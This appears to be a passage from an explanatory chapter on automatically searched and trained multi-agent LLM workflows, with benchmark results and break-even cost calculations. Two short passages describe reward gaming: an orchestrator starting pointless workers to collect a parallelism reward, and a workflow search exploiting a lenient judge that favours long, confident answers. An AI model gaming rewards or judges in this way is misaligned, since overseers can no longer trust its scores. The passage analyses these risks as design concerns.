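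Zhang and colleagues used HumanEval to test whether a workflow found with one model works well with another. A workflow found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 94.7% with that model but 90.8% with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, the workflow found using that model scored 94.7%, and the best hand-designed method scored 91.6%. On about 131 test problems, the DeepSeek-V2.5 workflow therefore solved roughly five fewer than the GPT-4o mini workflow and one fewer than the best hand-designed method. With GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both workflows found by search beat the hand-designed methods, by two problems at most.

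### Cheaper and more selective searches

ADAS and AFlow produce one workflow for a whole question set, so an easy question goes through the same steps as a hard one. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet*, describe a system called MaAS that builds a workflow for each question. A small neural network reads the question, picks operators layer by layer, and can stop early. Training maximises the average of:

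U − λC

Here U measures whether the answer is right, C is the number of tokens used, and λ sets how much token use matters. For each training question, code samples several workflows and raises the probability of those that are accurate and use few tokens. A model also rewrites the operators' prompts based on their results.

Training MaAS on MATH, a set of competition math problems, cost $3.38, compared with $22.50 for an AFlow search. Running it cost a quarter as much as running AFlow's workflow. Across six benchmarks, MaAS scored 0.54% to 11.82% higher than other agent teams. The paper also reports that MaAS carries over to other question sets and models.

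*Multi-Agent Design* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) examined which parts of a team are worth searching. Better prompts often raised accuracy more per token than additional agents did, and few team structures helped. On HotpotQA, where questions draw on several articles, debate added 3%, and every other structure tested either didn't help or made results worse. This fits the earlier finding that replacing a team's roles hurt accuracy far more than replacing its connections.

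Their system, MASS, therefore starts with prompts. It optimises the prompt of a single agent, then the prompts of small blocks such as a debate or a reviewer, and measures how much each block helps. It builds candidate teams mostly from the useful blocks, picks the best team, and optimises all its prompts together. This avoids testing many poor structures, but it still requires a prompt search for every block. MASS also tunes each team to one task, so a new domain requires a new search.

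GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches only over prompts. A model reads the full record of a few runs, including error messages, identifies what went wrong and rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on those examples, code scores it on the validation set. GEPA keeps any version that scores best on at least one example, so it can keep a prompt that handles an unusual case even if the prompt's average score is low.

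Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat the choices that earned high rewards. GEPA scored up to 20% higher with as few as one thirty-fifth of the runs. It can learn more from each run because it uses error messages, which can explain a failure, rather than only a numerical reward. Prompts optimised for the small model Qwen3 8B also improved GPT-4.1 mini, so GEPA's prompts carried over between models to some extent.

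Three papers from 2026 widen what these searches cover. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* follows AFlow's loop but records each workflow's cost as well as its score, and adds a critic model that revises every proposed change. *MoFlow* generates workflows for several objectives at once. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* searches over skills, choosing a skill's structure separately from refining its content. Other searches change the whole harness, and the previous section describes their mixed results on new models.

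### One model in place of a team

A single model can be trained to behave like a team of agents. *Chain-of-Agents*, a 2025 paper from the phone maker OPPO, does this by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another system. The researchers ran a team of agents on many tasks, kept the successful runs, and rewrote each one as a single transcript in which a planner, tool users and a verifier take turns. They trained a model to produce such transcripts, then improved it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

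The trained model plays all the roles in one context, so it needs no handoffs. The researchers reported that it used 84.6% fewer tokens than ordinary agent teams. However, when the model acts as verifier, its context already contains all the planner's reasoning, so it lacks the fresh view a separate verifier would have.

OPPO's next model, *A²FM*, also learns how much effort a question needs. It has 32 billion parameters and can answer at once, reason first, or use tools. It first learned from about 11,000 example runs, each labelled with one of these three modes. Reinforcement learning on 6,000 questions then taught it to choose between them.

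For each of those questions, the model made 12 attempts: three in each mode, and three in which it chose the mode itself. The reward for an attempt was:

accuracy × effort × format

Accuracy was 1 if a judge model accepted the answer and 0 if not, and format was 0 if the output broke the rules of its mode. Effort was 1 except when the model used reasoning or tools on a question it could usually answer at once. Such an attempt received 1 − p², where p is the share of the nine assigned-mode attempts that succeeded. If eight of the nine succeeded, a correct answer with reasoning earned 1 − (8/9)² = 0.21, while a correct immediate answer earned 1.

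The trained model answered 61.1% of the easy questions in SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions, without reasoning or tools, but only 5.3% of the difficult ones. The table compares it with versions restricted to one mode, using the text-only questions in GAIA and HLE:

| Mode | GAIA | AIME 2025 | HLE | Cost per 1,000 correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses | 57.3% | 70.4% | 16.7% | $4.87 |
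| Always tools | 60.7% | not given | 20.6% | $7.32 |
| Always reasoning | not given | 70.4% | 13.4% | $8.89 |

Letting the model choose cost 33.5% less per correct answer than always using tools and 45.2% less than always reasoning. It also lowered accuracy on GAIA and HLE, because the model sometimes skipped a search it needed. The paper reports these costs for SuperGPQA in one passage and for four general-knowledge sets in another. The costs include tokens but not web search fees.

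A²FM did about as well on GAIA as OAgents, a hand-built agent framework that scored 58.3% with the larger model GPT-4.1. It also beat the *Chain-of-Agents* models, which scored 55.3% on GAIA with a version trained for search and 59.8% on AIME with a version trained for code. A single A²FM model handles both search and code.

### Rewarding useful parallel work

Moonshot AI's early 2026 technical report on Kimi K2.5 describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to train a model to run a team of agents, called an agent swarm, rather than replace one. Training updates only the orchestrator. The workers run on a fixed earlier version of the model, and training treats their reports like search results. If the workers learned too, it would be hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from how the orchestrator divided the task or from a worker's mistake.

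The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The last part, r_perf, measures the quality of the final result. When trained on r_perf alone, the orchestrator tends to do everything itself, because its early attempts at delegation often fail. Moonshot therefore adds r_parallel, which rewards creating workers. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by starting pointless workers, so r_finish rewards subtasks that workers complete. Both λ terms shrink to zero during training, leaving only r_perf.

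Moonshot also limits the number of critical steps in each attempt, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest worker in each batch. Suppose an orchestrator takes 4 steps and divides 30 steps of work among three workers. An even split takes 4 + 10 = 14 critical steps. If one worker gets 24 steps and the others get 3 each, the total is 4 + 24 = 28. The limit therefore encourages even splits, much as the latency-aware training described earlier targets the slowest path. It does not discourage token use, since extra workers add no critical steps unless one of them is the slowest in its batch.

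On BrowseComp, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with the swarm. But a single agent that cleared its history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so about four fifths of the gain was possible without multiple agents. The swarm had a clearer advantage in speed. On WideSearch, which asks for many separate facts, it was 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%. Trained orchestrators can still misjudge a deadline, as Kimi Code, running a later Moonshot model, did when it rebuilt seqtk.

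### MACA: learning who should work next

Kimi's orchestrator can create any worker it likes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Coordination Adaptation via Structure-Guided Orchestration*, argue that so much freedom wastes tokens, while a fixed structure cannot respond to what happens during a run. Their system, MACA, learns a flexible structure and then an orchestrator that works within it:

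1. Code compares the question and token budget with a description of each available agent, and drops the agents that seem irrelevant.
2. A small network, trained on successful runs, estimates how useful it would be for each agent to pass its work to each other agent.
3. The orchestrator chooses the next agent or stops. Its reward rises with accuracy and falls with token use, and it also loses reward for straying far from the structure in step 2.

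Without the learned structure, accuracy on two benchmarks fell by an average of 14.5 points. Without the trained orchestrator, it fell by 2.3 points and token use rose by 19%.

The next table shows the paper's average results across six sets of programming, mathematics and general questions, all using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. AgentPrune deletes links between agents, and Puppeteer trains an orchestrator without a learned structure.

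| System | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 57.1% | 246 |
| Vote over five answers | 59.4% | 1,711 |
| AgentPrune | 57.6% | 2,858 |
| MaAS | 56.5% | 3,120 |
| Puppeteer | 66.5% | 3,791 |
| MACA | 68.6% | 1,991 |

The paper's headline figures are an accuracy gain of 8.42 percentage points (given as 8.42%) and 43.19% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain compares MACA with the average of AgentPrune, MaAS and Puppeteer. MACA leads Puppeteer, the best of the three, by only 2.1 points. The average also includes a strange MaAS score of 43.8% on a set of science questions where a single call to the same model scored 83.1%. If MaAS had matched the single call there, MACA's average gain would be about 6 points. In the paper's table, MACA's token saving ranges from 30% against AgentPrune to 47% against Puppeteer.

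The comparison with voting is more useful because the two methods used similar numbers of tokens. MACA used 16% more tokens than a vote over five answers and scored 9.2 points higher, one of the better results for a team with similar token use. But MACA had also trained on 96 to 731 questions from each benchmark, while voting needed no training, so the gain may not come from coordination alone. Training took 15 to 30 hours per benchmark on servers with eight GPUs. MACA also led on three of the benchmarks with the larger Llama 3.1 70B. However, its tests used new questions from benchmarks it had trained on, not new kinds of task.

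### What people still have to supply

Search and training remove much of the work of writing prompts and arranging agents, but they require scored tasks, which someone has to prepare. ADAS needed only 20 to 128 validation questions per domain, because each had a known answer. The AFlow paper covers only tasks that code can score numerically. The investment firm has such scores for revenue and debt, but not for explanations of why revenue fell.

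A model could judge the explanations, but a search will exploit any weakness in the judge. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to long, confident answers, the search will select workflows that produce them. The financial-modelling study in the previous section found that a judge agreed much more closely with professionals when an expert had written detailed criteria. The firm's analysts would therefore have to write criteria and grade examples before the search could start. A hand-built system would require the same work, but a developer reading the output might notice that the judge was too lenient, while an automatic search would keep optimising for the judge's scores.

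People also write some of the components these systems use. MACA's researchers wrote the roles that its orchestrator chooses from, such as an arithmetic checker for mathematics and a bug fixer for code. A filings team would need different roles. AFlow depends less on such help. It scored 93.1% on GSM8K without its ready-made operators and 93.5% with them.

Training can also make a model dependent on specific tools. A²FM learned to use a web search, a page reader and a Python sandbox, and its reward fell to zero if it broke the expected format. To work with a filings database, it would have to apply what it learned to an unfamiliar tool or need more training. The coding models that failed outside their own harnesses show that such transfer can fail. A searched workflow is easier to change, because developers can read its code and add a tool. It is also easier to move to a newer model, because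 they can repeat the search without retraining anything.

### How many tasks pay for a search

A search pays for itself after this number of tasks:

one-off cost / saving per task

El and colleagues applied this idea to ADAS, using the cost per correct answer. Suppose the old workflow costs c₀ per question and is right with probability a₀, and the new one costs c₁ and is right with probability a₁. If the search costs D, the new workflow becomes cheaper per correct answer after:

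n = D / (c₀ × a₁/a₀ − c₁)

If the new workflow's cost rises by a larger factor than its accuracy, the denominator is negative and the search never pays for itself. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 62.8% to 67.8%, so the new workflow could cost at most 8% more per question for the search to break even. The search broke even after about 15,000 questions on both MMLU and DROP. On MGSM it never did, even though accuracy rose from 38.4% to 51.8%, because the workflows it found were too expensive to run.

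For long tasks, the search is the main expense, because every candidate workflow must run the whole task many times. Suppose the investment firm starts from the filings workflow with a verifier, which cost $0.43 per filing. An AFlow-style search with 20 rounds, five runs per round and 50 scored filings makes 5,000 runs, which cost $2,150 in total. Suppose the search finds a workflow that costs $0.30 per filing, and that analysts spend $4,000 of their time preparing the 50 examples. The new workflow might also make errors in 5% fewer filings, each of which costs $20 to correct, and the search might replace $5,000 of a developer's time.

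| What the firm counts | One-off cost | Saving per filing | Filings to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | $2,150 | $0.13 | 16,500 |
| Search and examples | $6,150 | $0.13 | 47,300 |
| Also fewer errors | $6,150 | $1.13 | 5,400 |
| Also developer time | $1,150 | $1.13 | 1,000 |

A smaller search costs less but is more likely to pick a workflow that scored well by chance. Running ten candidates once each on 20 filings would cost only $86. But if all ten had a true accuracy of 75%, the highest score would average about 89%, and the firm might adopt a workflow no better than its old one.

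The firm follows 30 retailers, which together file about 120 annual and quarterly reports a year. Even in the most favourable row, it would need more than eight years to recover the cost of the search. A data provider that processes 10,000 filings a month could recover the full $6,150 in less than three weeks if the new workflow also reduced errors.
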